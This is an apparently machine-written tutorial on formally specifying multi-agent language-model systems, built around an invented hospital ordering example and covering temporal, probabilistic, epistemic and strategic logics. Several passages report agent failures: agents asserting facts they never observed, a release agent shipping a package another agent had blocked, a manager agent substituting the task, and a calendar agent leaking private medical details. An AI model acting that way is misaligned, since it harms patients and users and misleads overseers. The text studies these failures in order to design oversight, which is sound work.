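# Formal specification of multi-agent AI systems before deployment

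## What it means to specify a system of AI agents formally

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, written in a language with a mathematically defined meaning. It leaves open how the system does it. Engineers write such specifications for railway signalling, processors and distributed databases, ideally before building the system, so that a computer can search the design for violations while changes are still easy to make. The same methods now apply to systems of AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as sending a message, calling a software tool or changing a file. A multi-agent system is several agents working on one task, often alongside people.

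### A hospital ordering system

One invented example will serve throughout: a system that handles medicine orders in a hospital. Agent P reads a patient's notes and proposes an order. Agent C checks it for wrong doses and for clashes with the patient's other medicines. If the order is high-risk, H, a human pharmacist, decides whether to approve it. Agent D dispenses. The agents also write to the patient record as they go. The hospital has three requirements:

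1. Approval: D never dispenses a high-risk order unless H has approved that order.
2. Completion: for every order that P proposes, either D eventually dispenses it or someone refuses it.
3. One writer: no two agents write to the patient record at the same time.

These are still English sentences, if careful ones. The approval requirement becomes formal when it reads, for every order *o* and every time *t*:

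if *o* is high-risk and D dispenses *o* at *t*, then H approved *o* at some time *t′* < *t*.

The same *o* appears in both halves, so Monday's approval does not cover a similar order on Tuesday. The instruction "get the pharmacist's approval for high-risk orders" leaves this unclear.

Putting the English sentence into D's prompt, the instructions that a language model receives along with its task, is not enough, because a prompt is an input that makes some outputs more likely but doesn't rule out others. The prompt also reaches only D, whereas the approval requirement links an event at H's desk to a later event at D's cabinet, with several messages in between.

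Test suites have a different weakness, which is that they check individual runs when the requirement applies to all runs. Each test runs the system once on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with an expected one, so a hundred passed tests cover only a hundred runs. A design document covers the whole system, but it mostly describes how the parts work, in prose and diagrams that two engineers can read differently without noticing. The hospital will still want prompts, tests and a design document, and its engineers can check all three against the specification.

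### States, traces and properties

The remaining vocabulary is easiest to learn from part of the hospital example, using only agents P and D and the one-writer requirement. Suppose each agent checks whether the record is free before it writes. At any moment an agent is idle, ready (it has found the record free) or writing.

A *state* is a complete description of the system at one moment. Here it is a pair, such as (ready, idle), with P's condition first. A *transition system* is a set of states, a starting state, and rules for which state can follow which. This one starts at (idle, idle) and has three rules:

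- an idle agent may become ready if the other agent is not writing;
- a ready agent may start writing;
- a writing agent may finish and become idle.

In this subject, a *model* is a simplified mathematical description of the agents, the people and their surroundings. (The AI kind is always called a "language model" here.) The whole model in this case is that one agent moves at a time and either may move first. It has nine states, and the system can reach all of them.

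A *trace* is one possible run, written as a sequence of states. Here is an unfortunate one:

(idle, idle) → (ready, idle) → (ready, ready) → (writing, ready) → (writing, writing)

Both agents checked the record before either wrote to it, so both found it free. Each agent followed its own rule at every step, but the last state breaks the one-writer requirement. A trace that shows how a property fails is a *counterexample*. *Model checking* is the automatic search through every reachable state of a model for such a failure, though a person can search nine states on paper.

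The requirements come in two kinds. A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, gives the exact definitions. Let Σ be the set of states, and let a property L be the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. (A run that stops counts as infinite if its last state repeats for ever.) Then L is a safety property if

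for every trace σ outside L there is a number *k* such that, for every infinite continuation ρ, the first *k* states of σ followed by ρ are also outside L.

Those first *k* states are a "bad prefix": after them nothing can repair the run. The five states above are one. L is a liveness property if

for every finite trace σ there is an infinite continuation ρ such that σ followed by ρ is in L.

So no finite trace can violate a liveness property. An order that has waited nine hours does not violate the completion requirement, since D may dispense it in the tenth. If the hospital wants every order settled within an hour, it has to include that deadline in the requirement. The requirement then becomes a safety property, and an observer with a clock can detect a violation.

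Repairing the small model with a lock shows what a liveness failure looks like. The lock makes checking and claiming the record a single step, so an agent either takes the record or waits. Only three states remain reachable, and the one-writer requirement holds in all of them. But the model now allows a loop in which P writes, finishes and writes again forever, while D never gets a turn. If D must update the record before it dispenses, this loop is a counterexample in which some order is never completed. Whether it matters depends on an assumption about the surroundings, for instance that an agent that keeps asking for the record eventually gets it.

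A specification needs both safety and liveness properties. A hospital system that does nothing meets the approval and one-writer requirements, and the software newsletter Computer Things notes that any system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. The completion requirement alone is also inadequate, because D could satisfy it by dispensing everything without approval. Mathematically, the two kinds of property are enough, since every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. But these three requirements are not enough for the hospital, because a system that refuses every order satisfies all of them.

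### What several agents add

The fault in the little model came from the order in which two agents took their steps, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly. Two agents that take five steps each can interleave them in 252 ways, and four such agents can do so in 11,732,745,024 ways. A model checker does not need to check each order separately, because many of them pass through the same states, but the number of states also grows.

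*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that has a language model draft a *protocol*, the rules for which agent may send which message or take which shared resource, and when. The tool then runs a model checker on the draft. In a task where agents share a codebase and coordinate only through locks, the number of reachable states rose from 525 with three agents to 2.1 million with seven. Xia, Li and colleagues point out that a protocol can succeed in every observed run and still stall under an order of events that nobody has tried.

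Locks can cause *deadlock*. Suppose P holds the patient record and waits for the stock list, while D holds the stock list and waits for the record. Neither can proceed. According to Xia and colleagues, adding locks without rules for taking them usually eliminates races but introduces deadlocks.

A formal specification also has to state what each agent can see. D cannot observe H's approval directly. It only has a message, perhaps from C, that H approved. D could receive that message without H having approved, and the requirement is for H's approval. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents built on 2026 language models held private files and credentials and worked for different people or organisations. They found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source unless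 the protocol forced it to.

One of the study's cases closely resembles the hospital example. In a software-release task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the release agent shipped it anyway. Agent D could likewise ignore Agent C's objection to an order unless a rule requires D to stop. The study relies on automated tagging, with people checking the most important tags, and is meant to show which failures occur, not how often.

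### How many failures come from specification

The usual reference for failure frequencies is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven open-source multi-agent systems to find out what had gone wrong in them. The seven included ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate software companies. For six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3, they reported failure rates between 41% and 86.7%, with each system tested on its own benchmark.

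Six expert annotators read about 150 traces and derived categories from what they read. Three annotators agreed poorly in the first round, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After rewriting the definitions, they reached 0.88 on new traces. The resulting Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 failure modes in three groups. OpenAI's language model o1 then labelled traces at scale, agreeing with the experts at a kappa of 0.77.

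In the April 2025 version, which covers just over 200 traces, 41.77% of the failures fall under "specification issues" (the paper's term for system design), 36.94% under misalignment between agents, and 21.30% under weak checking of results. In the October version, which covers 1,642 traces, the five system-design modes add up to 44.2%.

It is tempting to conclude that four failures in ten come from bad specifications. The modes themselves do not bear that out. These are the five, with their shares in the April version:

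| Mode in the specification group | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 17.14% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 10.98% |
| Not knowing when to stop | 9.82% |
| Losing the conversation history | 3.33% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 0.50% |

An agent can disobey a specification only if one exists. Losing the conversation history seems to be a memory fault, and repeated steps could have almost any cause.

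In a newer study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the step where the error entered. The symptom "disobey task specification" fitted 49 of the runs, but only 4 had begun with a defective brief. More often, an agent had made a wrong decision despite having adequate information (40 runs) or asserted something it had never observed (25). In ten runs, the error entered when a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents who answered never received the real question.

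The case for formal specification is stronger when judged by how many of these runs a good specification could have caught, whatever caused the failure. Wang and colleagues judged that task contracts and scope rules, fixed before work begins, would have helped in 64 of the 95 runs (67%). This evidence is tentative because the judgements came from a language model, Claude, reading the traces. For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues could compare the step where Claude placed the error with the step that human annotators had marked as the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. They report no human check of Claude's judgements about which controls would have helped, and nobody reran the failed tasks with the contracts in place.

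The share of failures attributed to specification also depends a good deal on the categories a researcher starts with. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates in which several open-weight language models discussed a question over more than one round. They found failures to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates and faulty consensus in 83.4%, and they gave most debates several labels. Their taxonomy has no top-level category for specification, so they could not count any failures under one. I would not average these studies, and a hospital should not either, because the researchers counted different things in different systems.

 

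The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Xia and colleagues ran agents under the same runtime with two sets of protocols, one that had passed the model checker and one that had not. Deadlock or livelock (in which agents stay busy without making progress) occurred in 31.1% of runs with the unchecked protocols and 14.1% with the checked ones. Of the 48 first drafts, 18 failed their first check. The researchers built the 48 tasks to test coordination, and the checker covered only safety properties, so the result does not show whether the agents did the work itself well.

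### From temporal logic to language-model agents

The logics used to specify agents formally are decades older than language-model agents. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually", as a way to reason about programs. In the early 1980s Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, developed algorithms for checking such formulas. Researchers in the 1990s extended the logics to agents. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff formalised belief, desire and intention. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi wrote the standard book on knowledge in distributed systems. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman devised a logic for describing what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. The agents in this work were idealised reasoners, or programs whose rules were all written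 by engineers. Nobody has written the rules by which language-model agents, which spread from about 2023, make decisions, and much of the recent work specifies the messages, permissions and shared resources that surround those decisions.

### The order of the work

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), divides the field into specification, verification and enforcement. For the hospital, the work breaks down further. Someone first has to derive requirements from the hazards and goals, and these must be at least as exact as the three requirements above. The next step is to choose a logic that can express them. The engineers then describe the pharmacist's part, the messages and resources that pass between the agents, and the agents themselves, whose decisions the engineers cannot predict.

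Once they have a model and a specification, they can check the design. They also have to check the specification, because a design may satisfy every formula and still do something the hospital never wanted. Language models can draft the formulas, which raises the question of how often the drafts are right. Once the system exists, something must keep it within its specification while it runs. The hospital then has to decide whether, and how strongly, the evidence supports letting the system handle real orders.

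## From hazards and goals to precise requirements

The hospital's three requirements are sensible, but nothing so far shows that they are the right ones or that they are sufficient. To find out, safety engineers analyse the hazards, write a requirement for each one in ordinary language, and settle the ambiguities with someone who knows the work. They then rewrite each requirement in a restricted English that a tool can translate into logic.

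### Starting from what can go wrong

A hazard analysis takes the intended steps one at a time and looks for ways in which each could do harm. One method, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), prompts the analyst with five guide words. For the step "D dispenses the order" they might produce these hazards:

- Omission: D never dispenses an approved order.
- Commission: D dispenses an order that H refused.
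- Early: D dispenses before H has decided.
- Late: D dispenses an antibiotic six hours after the patient needed it.
- Value: D dispenses the wrong dose.

The completion requirement rules out the omission. For high-risk orders, the approval requirement rules out dispensing after a refusal or before a decision. Nothing on the hospital's list rules out late dispensing or a wrong dose, so the list needs at least two more requirements.

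System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits accidents in which every component works as designed, like the race between P and D for the patient record. The analyst starts with the losses that matter, works back to the hazardous states and the control actions that could cause them, and turns each unsafe action into a constraint. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool in which the controllers include a language model, an export gate and an on-call engineer. One hazard is that the tool emails a report before validation errors are resolved.

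Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to language-model agents. They list everyone the system affects, work out what each person values, and restate each value as a loss to avoid. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. When a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a conflicting work meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. The English requirement is that such emails leave out private information unless the user authorises it, but the agent would still have to judge what is private. The formal version treats every detail of an event as private from anyone not attending it, so the agent doesn't have to make that judgement.

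### FRET and its sentence form

NASA's Ames Research Center develops FRET (the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), an open-source tool for translating requirements from English into logic. The engineer types a requirement in a restricted English called FRETISH, and FRET generates the formula. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that FRETISH let requirements engineers and logicians work together without much training on either side, and that it linked each formula back to its original sentence.

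A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields, which Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, define. This one uses them all:

`in night_shift upon clash_found AgentC shall with probability >= 0.99 within 60 seconds satisfy pharmacist_alerted`

| Field | In the example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | `in night_shift` | The mode of operation in which the requirement applies; if absent, the whole run |
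| Condition | `upon clash_found` | What triggers the response |
| Component | `AgentC` | The part of the system that must comply |
| Shall | `shall` | That the sentence is a requirement |
| Probability | `with probability >= 0.99` | How likely the response must be to meet its timing |
| Timing | `within 60 seconds` | When the response must hold |
| Response | `satisfy pharmacist_alerted` | What must be true |

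FRET requires only the component, "shall" and the response, but leaving out an optional field can change the meaning substantially. For example, `upon clash_found AgentD shall satisfy order_blocked` specifies no timing, so FRET defaults to "eventually", and AgentD may dispense the order first and block it later.

Adding `immediately` repairs the sentence. With *c* for "clash found" and *r* for "order blocked", the core of the formula is then

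G((¬*c* ∧ X *c*) → X *r*) ∧ (*c* → *r*)

where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The part before the last ∧ covers a clash that appears during the run, and the part after it covers a clash that is there from the start. The word `upon` triggers the response only when the condition becomes true. The alternative, `whenever`, triggers it at every step at which the condition is true.

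FRET puts the probability field after the condition, so that the probability applies only when there is a clash. Suppose one order in 200 contains a clash. If the 99% applied to the whole sentence, "if there is a clash, C alerts the pharmacist", C could ignore every clash and still comply, because 99.5% of orders have none.

Automatically generated formulas can be wrong. When Mavridou and colleagues tested their generator on random models, they found that formulas from an early version imposed no constraint if the mode named in the scope never ended. FRETISH also can't express every requirement. They could write 334 of 391 requirements from the literature, a public benchmark and the aerospace company RTX in it, but not, for instance, one about an event "between 0.5 and 2 time units" from the start.

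### What an approval covers

The FRETISH grammar has no phrase for "every order", so the hospital's engineers would write the approval requirement for one arbitrary order:

`upon high_risk AgentD shall before dispensed satisfy approved`

Here `approved` is true only at the moment H approves. Once the order becomes high-risk, D may not dispense it until H has approved it.

Suppose P proposes 5 mg of a high-risk medicine and H approves. P then reads a new blood test and changes the order to 10 mg, and D dispenses 10 mg. This trace satisfies the requirement because the order was high-risk throughout, so `high_risk` never became true a second time. The earlier formula, with its order *o* and times *t* and *t′*, does not clearly rule out the trace either, since *o* may still count as the same order after P doubles the dose.

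If the hospital wants an approval to cover only the version that H saw, it needs another requirement:

`whenever high_risk & amended AgentD shall before dispensed satisfy approved`

If `amended` is true only at the moment of a change, D violates this requirement by dispensing the 10 mg. The English wording, "unless H has approved that order", fits both readings. Pharmacists should choose between them, because asking H again after every change is safer but delays orders in which P has only corrected a spelling mistake.

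An engineer might write `whenever high_risk` in the first version to make it stricter. FRET would then impose the requirement again at every step while the order is high-risk, including the step at which D dispenses it. Because `before` forbids dispensing at the step where the requirement starts to apply, D could never dispense a high-risk order, even if it was approved.

### 146 requirements for a dressing robot

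Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, carried out the whole procedure for a robot that helps people dress. The hazards came from Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, who found 105 robot errors with SHARD and 41 user errors with STPA. They noted that their analysis left out harm to pets or relatives near the robot, and that engineers alone might miss the long-term effect of repeated small annoyances on the user.

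Hazel Taylor and colleagues derived 146 English requirements from these hazards. They sorted these into six categories using a scheme that Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues had built from 361 requirements in 14 sources (*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, 2026).

An expert on the dressing robot first reviewed all 146 sentences, and two researchers then rewrote them in FRETISH. The dressing expert checked every result against the intended behaviour, and a FRET expert checked the formalisation. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the dressing expert over unclear wording. The discussion averaged about four minutes per requirement, whereas the FRET developers spent about 30 hours with RTX on 21 requirements, or about 86 minutes each. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a hospital should plan for the larger one.

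The researchers turned the 146 requirements into 117 distinct formal ones by splitting some sentences and merging others. One requirement, S17, dealt with a user who gets in the robot's way. It recommended tracking the user's position, alerting the user at a boundary "and/or" providing an emergency stop. The researchers split it into three separate requirements, which removed the choice that "and/or" had left to the builder. One of the three, that the robot pause and remind the user to keep still, goes beyond the wording of S17. It is also identical to a requirement from another stage of dressing, so the two count as one.

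Merging requirements can lose meaning. One requirement was that the robot listen for speech while it plays audio, and another was that it stop the audio when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETISH sentence, which includes only the stopping. Because of such losses, Chakraborty and colleagues keep the links to the original sentences. Three of the formal requirements appear in more than one category, so if the total of 117 counts them once in each, there are about 114 distinct requirements.

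The timing words show what kind of requirements these are:

| Timing | Meaning | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| `immediately` | At the same step as the trigger | 44 |
| `before` | Ahead of a named event | 38 |
| `always` | At every step | 15 |
| `within` | No later than a stated limit | 10 |
| None given | FRET supplies "eventually" | 4 |
| `eventually` | At some step, with no limit | 3 |
| `after`, `never`, `at the first timepoint` | As the words suggest | 1 each |

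Immediate responses and ordering constraints make up 82 of the 117 requirements (70.1%). The earlier projects in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) mostly used "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference may arise because a robot that shares a physical task with a person has to react to and wait for that person, but this is a single case. The hospital's agents also share a task with a person, and the approval requirement is an ordering constraint. In the logic, "immediately" means "in the same step", which does not show that the physical robot stops without delay.

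#### Who chose the numbers

FRET cannot turn "timely" into a formula until someone supplies a time limit. The researchers wrote "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in two others. A tick is one step of the model, so 5 ticks cannot be converted to seconds until someone sets the length of a step. The researchers turned "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions into a probability of at least 0.9. All these numbers are based on the dressing expert's experience of laboratory experiments. Nobody derived them from injury data or consulted the people the robot would dress.

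The 0.9 allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. It sets no limit on false alarms, so a robot could satisfy the requirement by reporting a collision at every step. A hospital that wants C to detect clashes "accurately" needs one numerical limit for missed clashes and another for false alarms, and its pharmacists should choose both.

#### Could any robot satisfy them all?

A set of requirements is realisable if some system could satisfy them all whatever its surroundings do. Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's realisability check on each category separately. Only two categories, one with nine requirements and one with a single requirement, passed without problems. In the safety category, the checker crashed on one group of related requirements, timed out on two, and found four that no robot could satisfy even at the first step. The researchers attribute this to missing assumptions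 about how the robot and the user start out, and they found similar faults in three other categories.

The check also found a contradiction between two requirements. One required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever ambiguity or risk is present. The other required it to use several channels of communication before confirming an incomplete spoken command. The robot cannot meet both requirements when a spoken command is both ambiguous and incomplete.

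The researchers revised the first of these so that, whenever ambiguity or risk is present, the robot must use several channels before it confirms. They reran the check but do not report the result. The revision also changes the requirement's meaning, for the same reason that `whenever high_risk` would stop D from dispensing. The original required the robot to confirm whenever ambiguity or risk was present, but the revision forbids it to confirm at those moments and never requires it to confirm later.

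The check ignored probabilities. It also ran on each category separately, so it could not find a contradiction between a safety requirement and a communication requirement, even though requirements from the same hazard sometimes went into different categories.

### Patterns and goals

Many requirements have the same shape. A requirement pattern is a sentence with gaps and a matching formula, so an engineer can fill in the gaps without writing any logic. The Specification Pattern System is a well-known collection of patterns, while EARS has five informal templates. FRET's field options combine into 560 patterns. Five of these cover 69.8% of the 334 requirements that FRET's developers could express, but only 3 of the 21 from RTX's aircraft system.

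Patterns work well when the hospital already knows what it wants and which agent is responsible, as with the one-writer requirement. They do not help it find out whether its requirements are sufficient or which agent should be responsible for each. KAOS, a goal-oriented method, starts from those questions. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) explains that the analyst begins with goals for the whole system and keeps asking how to achieve them, dividing them into subgoals until each can be assigned to a single agent. The analyst can also work upward, asking why a low-level rule exists to find the goals behind it. Subgoals assigned to the software are requirements. Those assigned to people or devices outside the software are assumptions, because the software cannot enforce them.

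The analyst can then check that the requirements are sufficient. With R for the requirements, As for the assumptions and Dom for known facts about the domain, every goal *g* must satisfy

R, As, Dom ⊨ *g*, and R, As, Dom ⊭ false.

Together the three must imply the goal, and they must not contradict one another, because contradictory statements imply any conclusion. Suppose the hospital's goal is that no patient receives a dangerous medicine that H has not reviewed. The approval requirement does not imply this goal, because it covers only orders that the system has marked as high-risk. If C marks a dangerous order as routine, D can dispense it without breaking any rule. The hospital therefore also needs a requirement about how C marks orders.

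KAOS also has ready-made patterns for splitting goals, which can expose a missing subgoal. To show that every pending order is eventually settled, a team might propose two subgoals, that H eventually comes on duty and that any order pending while H is on duty is eventually settled. The matching pattern includes a third subgoal, that a pending order stays pending until someone settles it. Without that subgoal, P could lose the order from its conversation history before H comes on duty.

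This takes more work than filling in a pattern, and van Lamsweerde recommends the fully formal version only for critical parts. It is worth the effort for the approval requirement, which involves C, H and D. A program can check the links between KAOS goals and their subgoals, which *ArgRE* (2026) gives as a further reason to choose KAOS over i\*, a rival method that maps which people and agents depend on which. *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) objects that KAOS puts everyone's goals in a single tree and leaves out the communication between agents. The single tree is tolerable when one hospital owns all the agents, but it would be a poor fit for agents that work for different organisations. In either case, the messages need their own specification.

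### Requirements that an agent cannot meet

A clear requirement can still be assigned to an agent that cannot meet it. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), Letier and van Lamsweerde proved that an agent cannot realise a goal exactly when at least one of five conditions holds. The table applies these conditions to the hospital.

| Problem | Hospital example | Possible repair |
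|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot observe the condition | D must wait for H's approval, which it does not see | Give D a record of approvals, and make something else responsible for its accuracy |
| The agent cannot control the outcome | C must keep D from dispensing | C issues a block, and D must obey it |
| The goal depends on the future | P must not order for a patient who will go home within the hour | Use what P can know now, such as a signed discharge form |
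| Outside events can make the goal impossible | D must dispense a medicine that is out of stock | Guarantee the stock, or allow an exception |
| The goal has no time limit | D must eventually dispense | Add a deadline |

D could satisfy the approval requirement without seeing any approvals by refusing every high-risk order. Letier and van Lamsweerde rule this out because they count a goal as realisable only if the agent can meet it without being stricter than the goal requires.

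Their example of an unobservable condition is an autopilot that must enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot detect this movement directly, so it relies on a sensor that detects whether the wheels are turning. The repair works only if the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway, which is false when it aquaplanes. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies KAOS to machine-learning systems, has a similar case in which a car brakes safely for a pedestrian crossing only if the crossing is visible.

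For D, the corresponding assumption is that the record shows an approval only when H has given one. If C writes the record, this assumption depends on a language model recording approvals correctly. Wang and colleagues traced some failures to unfounded assertions by agents. It would be safer if the screen where H approves orders wrote the record and no agent could change it.

*4D-ARE* (2026) objects more generally that methods like KAOS assume agents behave consistently, while language-model agents are probabilistic and need prohibitions above all. KAOS can express prohibitions with its Avoid keyword. But the objection about consistency is right, because in KAOS an agent is responsible for a goal only if every one of its runs satisfies the goal, and no prompt can guarantee that for D. Doshi and colleagues propose having a separate program intercept each tool call and check it before it takes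 effect. For the hospital, the component field of the approval requirement should therefore name the software that unlocks the medicine cabinet, not `AgentD`.

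## Choosing a logic: time, probability, knowledge and ability

FRET turns its restricted English into temporal logic, which suits requirements about the order of events. A hospital might also require that its medicine fridge never stays warm for long, that D has good evidence for an approval before acting on it, or that the pharmacist can stop the system whatever the agents do. These requirements need other logics. Requirements in a richer logic usually take more computation to check, and for one useful combination of features, no program can check them in every case. Engineers therefore look for the weakest logic that can express their requirements.

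### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single traces. Its formulas begin with propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step, such as `ordered`. They combine these with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and five operators for time:

| Formula | True at a step of a trace if |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true at the next step |
| F φ | φ is true at this step or a later one |
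| G φ | φ is true at this step and every later one |
| φ U ψ | ψ is true at this step or a later one, and φ is true at every step until then |
| φ W ψ | either φ U ψ or G φ is true |

A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do. For one high-risk order, the approval requirement becomes

(¬dispense) W approve

D does not dispense before the step when H approves, and if H never approves, D never dispenses. With U instead of W, H would also have to approve eventually, so every justified refusal would violate the requirement.

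This formula lets D dispense in the same step as H approves, whereas the earlier version with *t′* < *t* required the approval to come first. Writing (¬dispense) W (approve ∧ ¬dispense) restores that order. The formula also doesn't restrict what D does after the approval, so D could dispense the same order twice. To rule out double doses, the hospital needs a separate requirement, G(dispense → X G ¬dispense).

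The completion requirement is

G(ordered → F(dispensed ∨ refused))

LTL has no variables that range over orders, so the engineers write a copy of each formula for every order in the model. If all orders shared the proposition `refused`, refusing one order would count as settling every order still waiting.

### Branching time

LTL cannot express that something remains possible. Suppose each order in one model may end in dispensing or refusal, while in another model C refuses every order. Every trace of the second model is also a trace of the first, so any LTL formula that holds in the first also holds in the second. The hospital therefore cannot use LTL to accept the useful system and reject the one that refuses everything, which is why the latter could satisfy all three of the hospital's original requirements.

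Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures from each state. It puts a quantifier directly in front of every temporal operator: A for "on every continuation" or E for "on some continuation". The hospital can now write

AG((ordered ∧ ¬clash) → EF dispensed)

so that every order without a clash has at least one continuation in which D dispenses it. A system that refuses everything violates this. A system that refuses nearly everything does not, because one continuation is enough.

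LTL can express some properties that CTL cannot. For example, the LTL formula FG ¬amended, which means that P eventually stops changing the order for good, has no equivalent in CTL. CTL\* contains both logics by allowing any LTL formula after A or E.

### Quantities and probabilities

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with comparisons between measured quantities, and gives the temporal operators time windows. For a medicine fridge, with temperatures in degrees Celsius and time in minutes, the hospital might write

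G(temp > 8 → F[0,10] temp ≤ 8)

Whenever the fridge is warmer than 8 °C, it must be back at 8 °C or below within ten minutes. (A fridge that touches 8 °C for one second in every ten minutes would pass, so the engineers may want to add how long it must stay there.)

STL also gives each trace a robustness value, the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the formula. For G(temp ≤ 8), the robustness is the smallest value of 8 − temp during the trace. A peak of 7.5 °C gives 0.5, and a peak of 9 °C gives −1. G and ∧ take the minimum of the values they cover, F and ∨ take the maximum, and ¬ reverses the sign. Engineers mostly compute robustness on simulated or recorded traces. Exhaustive checking of systems with continuous quantities is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer for all of them.

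Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) applies to models whose transitions have probabilities. The FRET sentence about alerting the pharmacist within 60 seconds becomes, if one step lasts a second,

Pr≥1[G(clash_found → Pr≥0.99[F≤60 alerted])]

The inner part requires the alert to arrive within 60 steps of a clash with probability at least 0.99. The outer part applies this requirement to every clash.

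Suppose each attempt by C to alert H succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.1^*k*, so two attempts are enough. If the second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first, two may not be enough, and the model has to include that dependence. When the probabilities of agents' choices are unknown, engineers use a Markov decision process, a model with both choices and random outcomes, and require the bound to hold whatever the agents choose.

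### What an agent can know

Epistemic logic adds an operator for knowledge. Two states are indistinguishable to D if D observes the same things in both. K_D φ is true in a state if φ is true in every reachable state that D cannot distinguish from it. The hospital's formula is

G(dispense → K_D approved)

where `approved` stays true once H has approved the order.

Suppose D's only evidence of approval is a message from C, and C can send that message by mistake. D then cannot distinguish a state where H has approved from one where H has not, so K_D `approved` is false in both. D violates the formula even if it dispenses an order that H did approve. If D instead reads an approval record that only H's own screen can write, no reachable state shows D an approval that H did not give, so K_D `approved` is true whenever D reads an approval.

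Any design that always meets the approval requirement must also satisfy the knowledge formula, even though the formula looks stricter. Suppose D may dispense in some state *s*, and let *s′* be any reachable state that D cannot distinguish from *s*. D's options depend only on what it observes, so it may also dispense in *s′*. The approval requirement covers that run too, so H must have approved the order in *s′*. Since this holds for every such *s′*, K_D `approved` is true in *s*. So if D's evidence is unreliable, no prompt can repair D unless it stops D from dispensing high-risk orders altogether.

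"Knowledge" here means what follows from an agent's observations, regardless of what the language model infers from them. D could observe a perfectly reliable record and still ignore it.

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge operators for groups as well as for single agents. A fact is distributed knowledge in a group if it follows from the members' combined observations. If P's notes record a penicillin allergy and C's database lists the ordered medicine as a penicillin, neither agent knows of the clash, but it is distributed knowledge between them. The hospital could require that H receive an alert in every such case, which would force P and C to share their information. Common knowledge is more demanding, since it requires that everyone in the group knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows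 it, and so on without end.

### What an agent can bring about

The CTL formula EG ¬dispense means that some run contains no dispensing. That run may depend on D choosing to hold back, so it gives the pharmacist no power over D. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express such power:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬dispense

This means that H alone can keep anything from being dispensed, whatever the other agents do.

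Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, give ATL its meaning through a kind of model called a concurrent game structure. It consists of:

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states, with the propositions that are true in each;
- at least one available move for each player in each state;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of moves.

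All players move at once. A strategy for a player is a function that assigns one available move to every finite history of states. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the players in group A have strategies such that ψ holds on every trace that can result from that state, whatever the other players do. CTL's quantifiers are the extreme cases, with E corresponding to the group of all players and the quantifier A to the empty group.

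#### A small game, checked by hand

Take one high-risk order, with H and D as the only players. The medicine cabinet has a lock that opens only after H approves.

| State | H's moves | D's moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | wait, approve, refuse | wait, try the cabinet | Waiting, approved or refused, as H chooses |
| Approved | wait, withdraw | wait, try the cabinet | Dispensing if D tries; if not, approved if H waits and refused if H withdraws |
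| Refused | wait | wait | Refused |
| Dispensing | wait | wait | Dispensing |

To find where ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬dispense is true, we start with the set of states in which `dispense` is false (waiting, approved and refused). We then remove any state in which H has no move that guarantees the game stays in the set.

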